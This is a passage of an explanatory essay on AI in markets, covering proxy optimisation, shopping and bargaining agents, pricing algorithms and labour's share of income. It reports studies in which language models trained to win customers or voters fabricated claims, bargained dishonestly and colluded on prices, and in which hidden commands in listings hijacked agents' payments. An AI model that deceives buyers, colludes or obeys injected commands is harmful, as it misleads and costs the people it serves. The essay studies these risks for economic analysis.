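When both hold, an optimiser that pushes the objective to its limit will eventually take the person below any given level of well-being, whatever method it uses. As the table shows, the easiest way to get more of what the objective counts is to take it from what the objective leaves out, and with each step the person loses more and gains less. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also showed that without compactness, the guarantee fails for some objectives.

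The theorem describes the end of the process and does not estimate how close any real firm is to it. It also assumes that the limits of production are fixed, though better technology might make boots both smarter and sturdier, and that nobody ever changes the objective. These are large gaps between the theorem and a real market, but the theorem still gives a good reason not to infer from a proxy's past record that a much stronger optimiser can use that proxy safely, since the record may come entirely from the first two rows.

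### Training language models to win customers

Sturdiness in the example could equally be honesty, an attribute that a sales pitch can trade away for appeal. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether language models would make that trade without anyone asking them to. (The title alludes to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander about competition that makes everyone give up things they value.)

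A model wrote two sales pitches for a real electronics product from its description. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played twenty simulated customers, each with its own biography, who picked the pitch they preferred. The researchers then trained the model to write more like the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The researchers used the same method for campaign statements aimed at simulated voters and posts about news stories aimed at simulated social media users. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

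El and Zou trained two models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, both small by current standards. They measured success by how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's, with 50% meaning no improvement, and had GPT-4o check each message against its source. These are the results for text feedback, where "deceptive" means misrepresentation in sales and disinformation elsewhere:

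| Task | Model | Win rate above 50% (points) | Deceptive before training | Deceptive after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. After training, one pitch for a watch case mentioned its soft silicone, although the product description gave no material. A simulated customer liked the detail and could not check it, so training made such details more common even though it did not reward lying directly. Real people preferred the trained Llama's descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%.

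Gains in performance and rises in deception were less closely linked than the paper's summary suggests. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods, and the 14% rise was from 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%. Qwen became more deceptive in the sales task with almost no gain in sales, and Llama did better on social media while producing less disinformation. Selecting for winning can evidently make falsehoods more common, but the results don't establish that the falsehoods caused the wins.

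Experiments from 2026 with different designs from El and Zou's also found dishonesty by language models. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models write listings for real products in a simulated marketplace. When the models were under pressure to beat rivals, 63% to 80% of the attributes they added were false, even though they had been told to be honest. El and Zou counted deceptive messages instead, so the rates aren't comparable. Rewording the honesty instruction in six ways didn't reliably help. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), language models bargained with one side knowing more than the other. The better-informed side was systematically dishonest, and the other side was somewhat too trusting. The dishonesty showed in the offers, which went past the point where the other side should have walked away, while the language stayed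 bland.

There is also evidence that lying doesn't always help bidders win work. *Evolving Deception* (2026) studied models bidding against each other for jobs. Before the bidders had a chance to revise their strategies, models that reason at length before answering told more elaborate lies than the others but didn't win more often.

The customers in El and Zou's experiment bought once, remembered nothing and could not go to court, so the experiment measures what competition does without the usual safeguards.

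### What pulls profit back

Most boots don't leak, so those safeguards must often work. The simplest is that customers come back. The maker who sells at £70 earns £10 on a sound pair and £40 on a leaky one. If satisfied customers return each time with probability d and cheated ones never do, an honest maker earns on average £10/(1 − d) per customer in the long run, while a cheat earns £40 once. Honesty is more profitable when d is above 0.75. At a price of £90, the margins are £30 and £60, and the threshold falls to 0.5.

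A seller thus needs a margin worth protecting, as Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler argued in 1981. Competition would bring the lone bootmaker's price down from £70 towards £30 and supply the three customers who went without, but thinner margins also leave an honest seller with less to lose by cheating. In the marketplace that Yang and colleagues simulated, models with a distinctive product hardly fabricated anything, and fabrication rose sharply when many merchants sold the same goods. Competition also doesn't stop tanneries from polluting the river, since a tannery that pays for a filter loses business to one that doesn't.

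Reputation lets customers learn from one another's bad experiences. Yang and colleagues designed a rating system for a platform that receives only complaints, some of them mistaken, and never learns which claims are true. Their rule ignores complaints up to the level an honest seller would get by accident. Above that level it lowers the seller's rating, with larger cuts for high ratings because it assumes buyers check trusted sellers less. Honest sellers kept all their sales under this rule, compared with 91% under a flat penalty. Lower ratings also moved customers away from dishonest sellers.

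But the penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote. They became more honest only when the researchers followed each fall in rating with a short note suggesting that they reconsider whatever might have caused it. When the note persisted through later rounds, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points in the two worst models and by 17 and 34 in the others. A human shopkeeper who loses customers will usually wonder why without being prompted. No rule of this kind works when complaints about lies are no more common than mistaken complaints, which is likely for claims that buyers can never check, such as whether the leather is organic.

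When customers buy the same boots again, that is good evidence that they want them, because they have already worn them in the rain. Repeat use is much weaker evidence that people want a habit-forming feed or an app that students are afraid to leave. The company is maximising repeat use, so it can't also be the check on whether the product gives people what they want. More competition wouldn't necessarily help, and Bursztyn and colleagues favour limits on design features that make people fear being left out, even where platforms compete. Software that shops on a person's behalf might resist some manipulation, and firms could be paid according to how much their users benefit, but neither is a standard safeguard yet.

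The law can address some problems that customers can't. A tax can charge for the damage to the river, and a minimum standard can protect an attribute that profit doesn't reflect. In the table of boots, requiring a sturdiness of at least 2 would stop the firm at the best row. American law already forbids deceptive selling, and El and Zou based their test for misrepresentation on it. The claim about the invented silicone would probably fail that test. A layperson might find another of their pitches, which promised "high-quality materials", equally misleading, but it would be much harder to prove false in court.

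In all these safeguards, somebody notices what the proxy has left out and puts it back in. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that such corrections can keep an optimiser useful if the optimiser wastes nothing, each revised objective covers what people currently care about most, and the optimiser doesn't move too far between revisions. But customers take a season to discover a leak and a lawsuit can take years, while El and Zou's models changed their sales pitches after a single pass through 1,024 products.

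## What changes when AI agents buy and sell for people

The woman with £90 could have an AI agent buy her boots. She would tell it that she wants a waterproof pair for hill walking, and it would search, haggle and pay. An agent can read every listing and every review, so it might be harder for sellers to fool than she was. But the sale would then reflect the agent's interpretation of her instructions, and the boot factory would respond to that.

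A person's instructions to an agent, like any contract, would leave gaps that the agent might fill wrongly. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) nevertheless expect agents to bring real markets closer to Arrow and Debreu's ideal, because checking prices would take people so little effort. They also expect the delegation gap to cause two distortions.

### Wrong goods and wrong prices

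In the first distortion, the agent buys the wrong thing but prices stay the same. The woman gets boots that don't suit her, as if she had chosen badly herself, and nobody else is affected.

The second distortion works through prices. If many agents make the same mistake, their purchases raise the price of things people don't especially want, and prices no longer reflect how much people want one product compared with another. Even people who do their own shopping then pay the wrong price, and a shoe factory makes the wrong mix of shoes. According to Hadfield and Koh, this won't happen if the market is so large that no single consumer has much effect on prices, and the agents' mistakes are independent of each other and average zero.

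Suppose 10,000 buyers come at random from a population split evenly between people who want boots and people who want sandals, and each buyer's agent picks the wrong product 20% of the time. About 1,000 people who wanted boots get sandals, and about 1,000 who wanted sandals get boots. These mistakes cancel out, so boots still make up close to 50% of sales. The standard error of that share, which measures the typical variation due to chance, is 0.5 percentage points, the same as if all 10,000 people had shopped for themselves without mistakes. The factory can therefore still estimate demand accurately from sales, even though about 2,000 people have the wrong shoes.

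Suppose instead that the agents share a small bias toward boots. They fill every order for boots correctly, but they buy boots for one in ten of the people who wanted sandals. Only about 500 people get the wrong shoes, a quarter as many as before, but boots now make up 55% of sales, and the factory shifts leather from sandals to boots. Increasing the number of buyers to a million would shrink the standard error to 0.05 points but leave boots at 55% of sales.

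An equal error rate for every customer is not enough to make mistakes average zero. If 90% of the 10,000 buyers want boots and agents still get 20% of all orders wrong, about 1,800 people who wanted boots get sandals and only 200 who wanted sandals get boots. The boots' share of sales falls from 90% to 74%, so the errors inflate demand for the less popular product.

Human shoppers make shared mistakes because they see the same adverts and copy their neighbours. But if a handful of companies supply the AI agents that shop for people, millions of purchases could come from copies of one system that all have the same bias.

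### What shopping agents choose

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to test AI agents' preferences. Each page showed eight products in two rows of four, based on real Amazon listings. The researchers asked three language models to choose a product that would suit a typical person, in categories ranging from staplers to washing machines. They made 500 versions of each page, shuffling the products, changing prices and reviews, and assigning badges at random.

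Because the changes were random, the researchers could measure the effect of each one separately. This is how often the agents would buy a product that they otherwise chose 10% of the time:

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |

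All three models also favoured products in the top row. Moving a product up from the bottom row would have let its seller roughly double the price without losing sales to Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1, but raise it by only 17% with Gemini. GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two, and Gemini the right-hand side. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly helped, and the effect persisted when the researchers replaced the web page with a plain list of data.

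If several models shared the market, their preferences for the left or right side of the page would partly cancel out, but their shared preference for the top row and the badge would remain. The platform controls both, so it could shift a great deal of demand by choosing which product gets the badge, whether or not customers would like that product best.

The three models also spread their purchases differently. Claude bought one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two bought it about 25% of the time, and some brands of stapler never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, sales shifted substantially between products, and the model went from favoring the bottom row to favoring the top row. A factory owner watching her orders could not have told that the model, rather than her customers' tastes, had changed.

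Some choices were clearly mistakes. When listings were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When the only difference was a rating 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to pick the higher-rated listing 29% of the time. Newer models made fewer of these errors, and GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 have since been superseded, so these rates are probably out of date.

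The experiment had no human shoppers, so it does not show that agents shop worse than people. People also trust badges and favour items at the top of a page, and the agents' sensitivity to price was close to earlier estimates for humans. Allouah and colleagues also told the agents to buy for a typical person, which left out the differences between customers. When they told the agents to put price first, the badge mattered much less, although some position bias remained. Agents with clearer instructions might therefore rely less on badges.

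Sellers can exploit these leanings. The researchers asked another model to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agents, without inventing any features. This made no significant difference in three quarters of the cases, but in the rest the gains could be very large. One phone cover's market share rose by 23.6 percentage points with Gemini as the buyer. The earlier experiments on sellers trained to persuade suggest that competition would push some sellers to make false claims as well.

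### Agents on both sides of the counter

When businesses use agents too, the buyer's agent can also ask questions and weigh offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Microsoft, simulated such markets for Mexican restaurants and building contractors, with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent knew which dishes or services the customer wanted and which extras, such as outdoor seating. If the order met every requirement, the customer gained its value minus the price. Otherwise, she lost the price. The researchers set the value at twice the average price.

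When the agents were given the three best-matching businesses to choose from, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain. Results were worse when the agents had to search for themselves. The commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest place with the right menu, because they could ask about the extras.

Giving the agents more search results made them choose worse. When the number of results rose from three to a hundred, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses no matter how many they could see. This matters because one of the main reasons to want an agent is that it could consider far more options than a person.

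The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. They did so between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and hardly ever took the third. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. A restaurant in that market would gain more from replying faster than from improving its food. Every model tested had this bias, so using a mixture of models would not remove it.

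Results on manipulation were more encouraging, at least for the best models. Some businesses in the simulation claimed fake awards, invented reviews, or spread scares about food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others hid commands to the agent in their descriptions, which is called prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of it. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often sent all their payments to the cheating business.

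The market was artificial in several ways. Neither customers nor businesses learned from past purchases, so the market lacked the safeguard of repeat business. More importantly, each agent started with a complete and correct list of what its customer needed, so the experiment tested only how well agents shop once they know what somebody wants.

### Trading for real people

In December 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, ran a market in which AI agents traded real possessions for 69 of its employees. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, then the agents bargained for them with no human involvement. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. Participants rated the deals as fair on average, and 46% said they would pay for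 such a service. One man's agent understood his taste very well but missed that he already owned the same snowboard it bought him, which made the purchase pointless.

Anthropic ran the market three more times without exchanging the goods. In two of those runs, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. Those differences are large given that the average price was about $20. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

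The people with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale, against 4.05 for deals by Opus. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance. This may be partly because a few dollars matter little to somebody getting rid of an old bicycle. The participants were also volunteers at an AI company, trading with colleagues, so the experiment is weak evidence of how agents would treat strangers.

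If the gap between agents carried over to ordinary shopping, it would change people's purchasing-power weights. Suppose the man with £20 has a weak agent that pays 10% more for everything than other people's agents do. His £20 would then buy what about £18 buys for them, and production would serve him correspondingly less. If richer people can afford stronger agents, they would gain influence over production both by having more to spend and by paying lower prices.

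The instructions people gave their agents affected outcomes much less than the choice of model did. People who told their agents to bargain hard did not get significantly better prices once Anthropic adjusted for their higher asking prices. But instructions seemed to matter more in an earlier negotiation experiment by Imas, Lee and Misra. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that people's personalities affected how their agents behaved through the instructions they wrote, and that results varied more than usual.

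Anthropic's sequel, *Project Swap* (September 2026), directly tested how well agents could predict the preferences of the people they traded for. In a book exchange across six Anthropic offices, each participant chatted with Claude about their reading for about five minutes, and an agent then tried to trade their book for one they would enjoy. Participants also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared each participant's ranking with the agent's. The two rankings put 61% of pairs of books in the same order.

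Anthropic considers that accuracy, about 61%, surprisingly good for such a short conversation, though guessing would have got 50%. If agents chose between boots and sandals with the same accuracy, about 3,900 of the 10,000 buyers would get the wrong shoes. That comparison is probably too harsh, since many of the mistakes may have been between books the reader liked almost equally. The agents traded well, and Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to gaps in what they knew about the people they represented, which better bargaining would not have filled.

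A lack of information about individuals may also make the second distortion worse. An agent with little information about its principal must rely on a guess about what people generally like, and copies of the same model will tend to make the same guess.

Dating and hiring pose this problem in an extreme form, because so much about a person matters. In Annie Liang's 2025 model of "AI clones", which Hadfield and Koh summarise, software copies of people search for partners on their behalf. A clone can search an infinite population of other clones with almost no effort, but it is a slightly inaccurate copy of its owner. Liang showed that when enough traits matter, a person does better by meeting just two people and choosing between them, because even an unlimited search finds the best match for the clone rather than for its owner. Fewer traits matter when buying shoes, so the result is less worrying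 for ordinary shopping, but it suggests that a wider search cannot make up for a poor description of what somebody wants.

### How pricing algorithms keep prices high

Sellers delegate too, and algorithms already set many prices on online platforms. Suppose the lone bootmaker, whose most profitable price was £70, gets a rival who also makes boots for £30 a pair. Ten new customers come each day, willing to pay the same amounts as before, from £100 down to £10. If both shops charge £70, each sells two pairs and makes £80 profit a day.

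Either shop could cut its price to £69, take all four customers and earn £156 that day, £76 more than before. But if the rival sells at cost the next day and both then return to £70, the shop that cut its price loses the £80 it would have earned on the second day and ends up £4 worse off. If the rival took a week to react, the cut would bring in an extra £532 first, far more than the £80 lost afterwards. Fast reactions therefore make high prices easier to sustain, and software reacts faster than a shopkeeper.

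Pricing algorithms can learn to retaliate against a rival's price cuts without being programmed to do so. A reinforcement-learning algorithm tries different prices and comes to favour those that have earned the most over time. If two such algorithms set their prices partly according to each other's recent ones, each can learn that lower profits tend to follow a price cut. Prices can then end up where a cartel might have set them without anyone making an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

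Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that independent algorithms could set prices above the competitive level in repeated pricing games, and Fish and colleagues found similar behaviour in language models in 2024. Hadfield and Koh also point to evidence from German petrol stations, where algorithmic pricing began in 2017.

Prices can also stay high because the algorithms learn badly. Abada and Lambin suggested in 2023 that some algorithms stop experimenting too early and never discover that a lower price would earn more. When the researchers forced the algorithms to keep experimenting, prices moved towards the competitive level. Dou, Goldstein and Ji found a related problem in simulated financial traders in 2024. An aggressive trade that lost money through bad luck could make an algorithm permanently stop trading aggressively, and once all of them had stopped, they traded as cautiously as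 if they had agreed to. Better algorithms might avoid this kind of collusion, but they would probably also be better at keeping prices high by retaliating against competitors that cut them.

The newest evidence is mixed on whether AI agents collude or compete. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) lists collusion among the problems found in experiments with groups of Claude agents. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2026), Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar simulated a freelance website on which language models bid for jobs, built up reputations, and could skip a round of bidding to train. When the website revealed the previous round's winning prices, the agents kept underbidding one another and prices fell persistently. The difference may be due to the number of sellers. With only two, one can easily punish the other for a price cut, but with many,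 it is hard to punish one without hurting them all.

The lower prices had a downside for clients. When the agents could see winning bids, they also trained less, so they put less into the quality of future work. Tying pay to the quality of their work made them train more.

Even without collusion, a market of AI sellers may end up with only a few. A human freelancer can do only so many jobs at once, but an AI agent can run many copies of itself. In a version of the simulation with a hundred simple bidders, greater capacity let those with the best reputations take a disproportionate share of the work. Chiu and colleagues measured inequality between sellers with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all do equally well and close to 1 when one takes everything. It was 0.70 with one kind of job and 0.24 with 64. A market for a standard service could therefore shrink to a few sellers, which would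 make retaliation easy again.

### Deals that used to cost too much

Many worthwhile deals never happen because it takes too much time, effort or money to find a partner, bargain and check that the other side delivers. These transaction costs are central to Ronald Coase's economics. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak et al., 2025) treats AI agents as market participants that can search, negotiate and pay on their users' behalf.

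If 300 people fish in the tannery's river and share the £15 of damage from each pair of boots, each loses 5p. They could buy the £5 filter for less than 2p each, but none of them will spend their evenings tracking down the other 299 to collect the money. Agents could do that almost for free, which would put a price on a harm that market prices usually leave out. Each agent might still hold back its 2p, though, to try to get the filter without paying.

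*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) points out that firms can use agents to bargain with suppliers too small to be worth a human negotiator's time. It adds that the agents' systematic errors, like the gains, would then extend across all those contracts.

An AI agent can leave a person better off even if it chooses worse than she would. Shahidi and colleagues expect people to weigh the quality of decisions against the effort of making them. A shopper who could find boots worth £10 more to her by searching for two hours is still better off delegating if she values an hour at more than £5. Experiments that count only agents' mistakes leave out the effort saved, which may well outweigh the mistakes for most everyday purchases.

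Bargaining through software agents can fail because each side has a reason to make its agent stubborn. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a negotiator can gain by sending an agent who is less eager to reach a deal than she is. A principal can give software almost any preferences, which is hard to do with a human agent. Suppose the woman would pay up to £90 for boots that cost £30 to make. She tells her agent never to go above £40, and the shop tells its agent never to go below £80. Each instruction would have worked against a more flexible opponent, but together they prevent a deal worth £60 to the two sides combined. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which people design ever more stubborn agents and lose the gains from trade.

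The company that supplies an agent may also have interests that conflict with the user's. Shahidi and colleagues expect firms to compete to design and profit from agents, and a firm that took commission from shoe shops would have a reason to steer its users towards those shops. The losses in the simulated restaurant market came only from unintentional errors, so the experiment could not show how large this problem might become.

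### When mistakes lower prices

A shared error can sometimes help customers. Hadfield and Koh describe 2024 work in which Dai and Koh showed that purchasing agents' errors can change demand in ways that lower prices, and that consumers can be better off even after counting their losses from the mistakes.

For example, when the lone bootmaker's ten customers shopped for themselves, she charged £70 and sold four pairs. The buyers valued them at £100, £90, £80 and £70, so together they gained £60. If every customer instead used an agent that undervalued boots by £20, only two agents would buy at £70, so her most profitable price would drop to £60, at which she would sell three pairs. Those three customers would gain £40, £30 and £20, or £90 altogether. The customer who values boots at £70 would miss out on a £10 gain because his agent wouldn't buy, but customers as a group would still be £30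 better off than when they shopped for themselves.

Their gain comes out of the bootmaker's profit, which falls from £160 to £90. One fewer person gets boots, so the economy as a whole becomes less efficient. An agent might also cause such a distortion on purpose. In 2023, Ichihashi and Smolin modelled a system that biases its recommendations so that a monopolist has to charge less, much as a shopper might pretend to be less interested than she is.

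The error helps customers only if the agents undervalue the boots. If the agents overvalued them by £20, the bootmaker would charge £80 and sell five pairs. Two buyers would gain a total of £30, two would lose a total of £30, and the fifth would break even, so customers as a group would gain nothing. The bootmaker would make £250, almost three times what she earns when the agents undervalue her boots, so she would have a strong incentive to influence the agents.

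## What happens to wages and workers' influence when AI does the work

Most people get most of their money from work, so a machinist at the boot factory influences what the economy makes whenever she spends her wages. She also has some influence at work, where she can see faults that the customer with £90 couldn't see in the shop. If the factory switches to leather that she knows will leak, she can complain to the manager, refuse to stitch it, strike with her colleagues, or leave for a firm that makes better boots.

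Employees sometimes refuse work or protest to influence decisions that customers have no say in. In 1974, workers at a Rolls-Royce plant in Scotland refused to repair jet engines for the Chilean air force, which had helped to overthrow an elected government the year before. In 2018, Google decided not to renew a contract to analyse military drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. Workers don't always push firms towards what the public wants, and a union may strike to protect a slow and expensive way of working. But a firm that depends on people can only make things that enough people are willing to make. If AI did the work, firms would no longer face that constraint, even if everybody's income held up.

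### How more machines change labour's share

The labour share is the fraction of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the fraction that goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and other assets. Which share grows as machines multiply depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ% more machines per worker, so a high σ means that machines can easily replace workers.

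In a standard formula, K machines and L workers together produce

Y = (⅓K^ρ + ⅔L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

In a competitive market, a worker or a machine earns what one more of it would add to output. The capital share is then K^ρ/(K^ρ + 2L^ρ), which is one third when there is one machine per worker. This is what happens if each worker has 100 machines instead:

| σ | Capital share | Output | Wage |
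|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 1.5 times as high | 2.2 times as high |
| 1 | 33% | 4.6 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
| 2 | 83% | 16 times as high | 4 times as high |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 98% | 34 times as high | unchanged |

At σ = 0.5, extra machines are nearly useless without more people to run them, so firms compete for workers and owners earn almost nothing from their machines. At σ = 2, machines can do much of the work by themselves. Owners earn less from each machine than before, but there are so many more machines that the owners' share of income rises from 33% to 83%.

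Wages can rise while labour's share of income falls. At σ = 2, a worker earns four times as much as before, but labour's share drops from 67% to 17%. Her purchasing-power weight shrinks to a quarter of what it was because the owners' income grows fortyfold.

Trammell and Korinek (2023) reviewed the theory in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* and concluded that σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, is no higher than 1 today. They found that labour's share of income would fall towards zero under almost any standard assumptions if AI made machines a close enough substitute for workers to drive growth on their own.

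They are much less sure about wages. They compare robots to immigrants, who raise the total pay of the existing population if they bring different skills, though some occupations lose. But robots can also draw investment away from the equipment that makes people productive. Suppose that investors can buy either robots that make boots without human help or sewing machines for human machinists. If robots become twice as productive, investors move money from sewing machines to robots until both earn the same return, which leaves each machinist with less equipment. If equipment accounts for a third of the value that she and her sewing machine produce, her wage falls by 29%. To prevent such falls, human productivity would have to grow at least half as fast as robot productivity.

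Scarce land can also lower wages. If robots and people are perfect substitutes, both need land, and progress improves only the robots, then each additional worker becomes less valuable as the number of robots grows. Because natural resources account for less than 5% of income, Trammell and Korinek don't expect them to halt growth in the foreseeable future, but even a small need for land worsens the outlook for wages.

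### A ceiling on what work can earn

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, concludes that once computers could do every kind of work, nobody would pay a person more than it costs to have a computer do the same job. Suppose an hour of bookkeeping takes 50 units of computing, and each unit could otherwise have produced 40p worth of goods. A bookkeeper's hour is then worth at most £20. Her wage doesn't fall to zero, because a computer that keeps the books can't do something else at the same time. But as long as those two numbers stay the same, she can't earn more than £20 an hour, however rich everyone else becomes.

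Pascual Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy can't keep growing unless the amount of that work increases or its value rises without limit. His examples include energy, logistics, science and policing. Supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, can stay at the same level while the rest of the economy grows. As computing power grows, firms automate all the bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of people would limit growth. They may leave some supplementary work to people, but only where wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

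If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace every human worker, and A is what a unit of computing can produce. People and computers now simply add to one another, whereas before, each made the other more productive. Labour's share is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero as Q grows. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, summarised the result as a decoupling of economic growth from human labour.

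Labour's share of income could take years to fall even after the software existed. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million artificial researchers if AI used computing as efficiently as the brain. That capacity has doubled roughly every ten months. If it kept doubling at that rate, it would match the brains of 8 billion people after about eight years. Labour's share would then be about half, and it would fall to around 0.1% after another eight years. Restrepo cites estimates of the brain's computing power up to a thousand times higher, the highest of which would delay both dates by about eight years. Chip production may well not keep doubling for that long.

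Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AI. If 1% of the workforce, with a typical mix of skills, moved to a zone without AI, they would produce as much as 1% of the workforce did before AI. If they earned less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already employs everyone where they produce the most, so the move can't raise output, and their pay must be at least as high as before.

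The argument fails if the people in the zone need land or energy that AI firms also want. It also concerns only total pay, so a translator whose skill used to be rare could still earn less. Restrepo expects wages to adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power holds automation back. If software is the obstacle, a breakthrough could cut pay across a whole occupation at once.

### Three scenarios for 2030

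Restrepo describes where the economy might end up, but not when. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models how far the United States might get by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of a company that sells AI, published the paper. Its three scenarios are not forecasts and have no probabilities attached. "Cognitive workers" are managers, professionals, and sales and office staff, who make up 62% of employees.

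| In 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks done with AI | – | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
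| Other wages, compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

Labour's share falls in every scenario because AI moves tasks from people to machines. The model sets σ at 0.5, a value that was very good for workers in the earlier example, but here σ measures how easily one task can replace another. In the substantial scenario, AI takes part in 12% of tasks and does three quarters of those without a worker, while one new human task appears for every four that AI takes over. Workers therefore lose 12% × ¾ × ¾, or 6.75%, of their tasks, along with the pay. The tasks they keep become relatively scarce, which restores about 2% of labour's share. Machine rents rise because investors can't add machines fast enough, which lowers labour's share by another 1.5%. Altogether, the share falls from 60% of income to roughly 56%, a relative drop of about 6%.

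In the extreme scenario, AI makes GDP almost a third higher than it would otherwise have been, but labour's share of income falls by a quarter. Total pay is therefore about the same as it would have been without AI, and owners of capital receive practically all the extra income. Among workers, office staff lose out, while electricians and nursing assistants earn more because the economy has grown and AI can't do their jobs.

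The wage results depend heavily on how readily investors supply more capital. Average wages in the extreme scenario are 9.7% higher than without AI, but they would be 9.2% lower if the supply of capital responded a third as strongly to higher returns. If investors supplied any amount of capital at the usual return, wages would be 30% higher. Unemployment depends on how fast pay adjusts. If cognitive wages could fall immediately, they would drop by 42%, and only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed.

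Korinek and colleagues left out advances in robots, which could remove the electricians' advantage. They also left out the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so put others out of work.

### What has happened so far

Economists conventionally put the American labour share at about 60%. The exact figure depends on how statisticians treat the self-employed, whose income is partly a wage and partly a return on what they own. In the substantial scenario, the share falls by four percentage points in four years. It fell by slightly more than that over the four decades after 1980, but most of that decline came before today's AI systems, so we can learn little from it about their effects.

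Korinek and colleagues describe AI's effects on the American labour market as relatively muted so far, although its use has grown quickly. In late 2025, 18% of American firms used it. The three scenarios hardly differ before 2027, so muted effects today are consistent with all of them.

National averages could hide trouble for people starting out, since a firm can shrink its staff by not replacing those who leave. In August 2025, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from the payroll company ADP and reported that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same occupations saw no similar fall. The decline began in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT, but interest rates were also rising and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily in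 the pandemic. The economists controlled for shocks that hit whole firms, but they could not rule out every other reason a firm might stop recruiting juniors in particular.

In a Danish study from the same year, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found no significant change in earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. They combined surveys about chatbot use with official records for 11 exposed occupations. Both findings may be right, because a drop in hiring for junior jobs may barely change an average across workers of all ages. Danish employers may also have reacted differently from American ones. Freelancers, whose clients can switch to AI without dismissing anyone, seem to have been affected sooner. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found in 2024 that freelancers in exposed occupations on one online platform got less work and earned less after ChatGPT appeared.

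AI also changes workers' relative productivity. Trammell and Korinek cite studies in which it narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers in customer service, coding and writing, and others in which it widened the gap, for example in debating. So far there is reasonable evidence of pressure on some young workers and freelancers, but none of a general collapse in demand for labour.

### Will people pay for human work?

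Labour could keep a large share of income if people still wanted things done by other people. If customers always spent 30% of their money on human services, from childcare to live music, at least that share would go to workers no matter how many robots there were. Trammell and Korinek's review includes a similar case, in which output grows rapidly while labour's share stays constant, but they treat it as a technical possibility that depends on a very particular balance between machines and labour.

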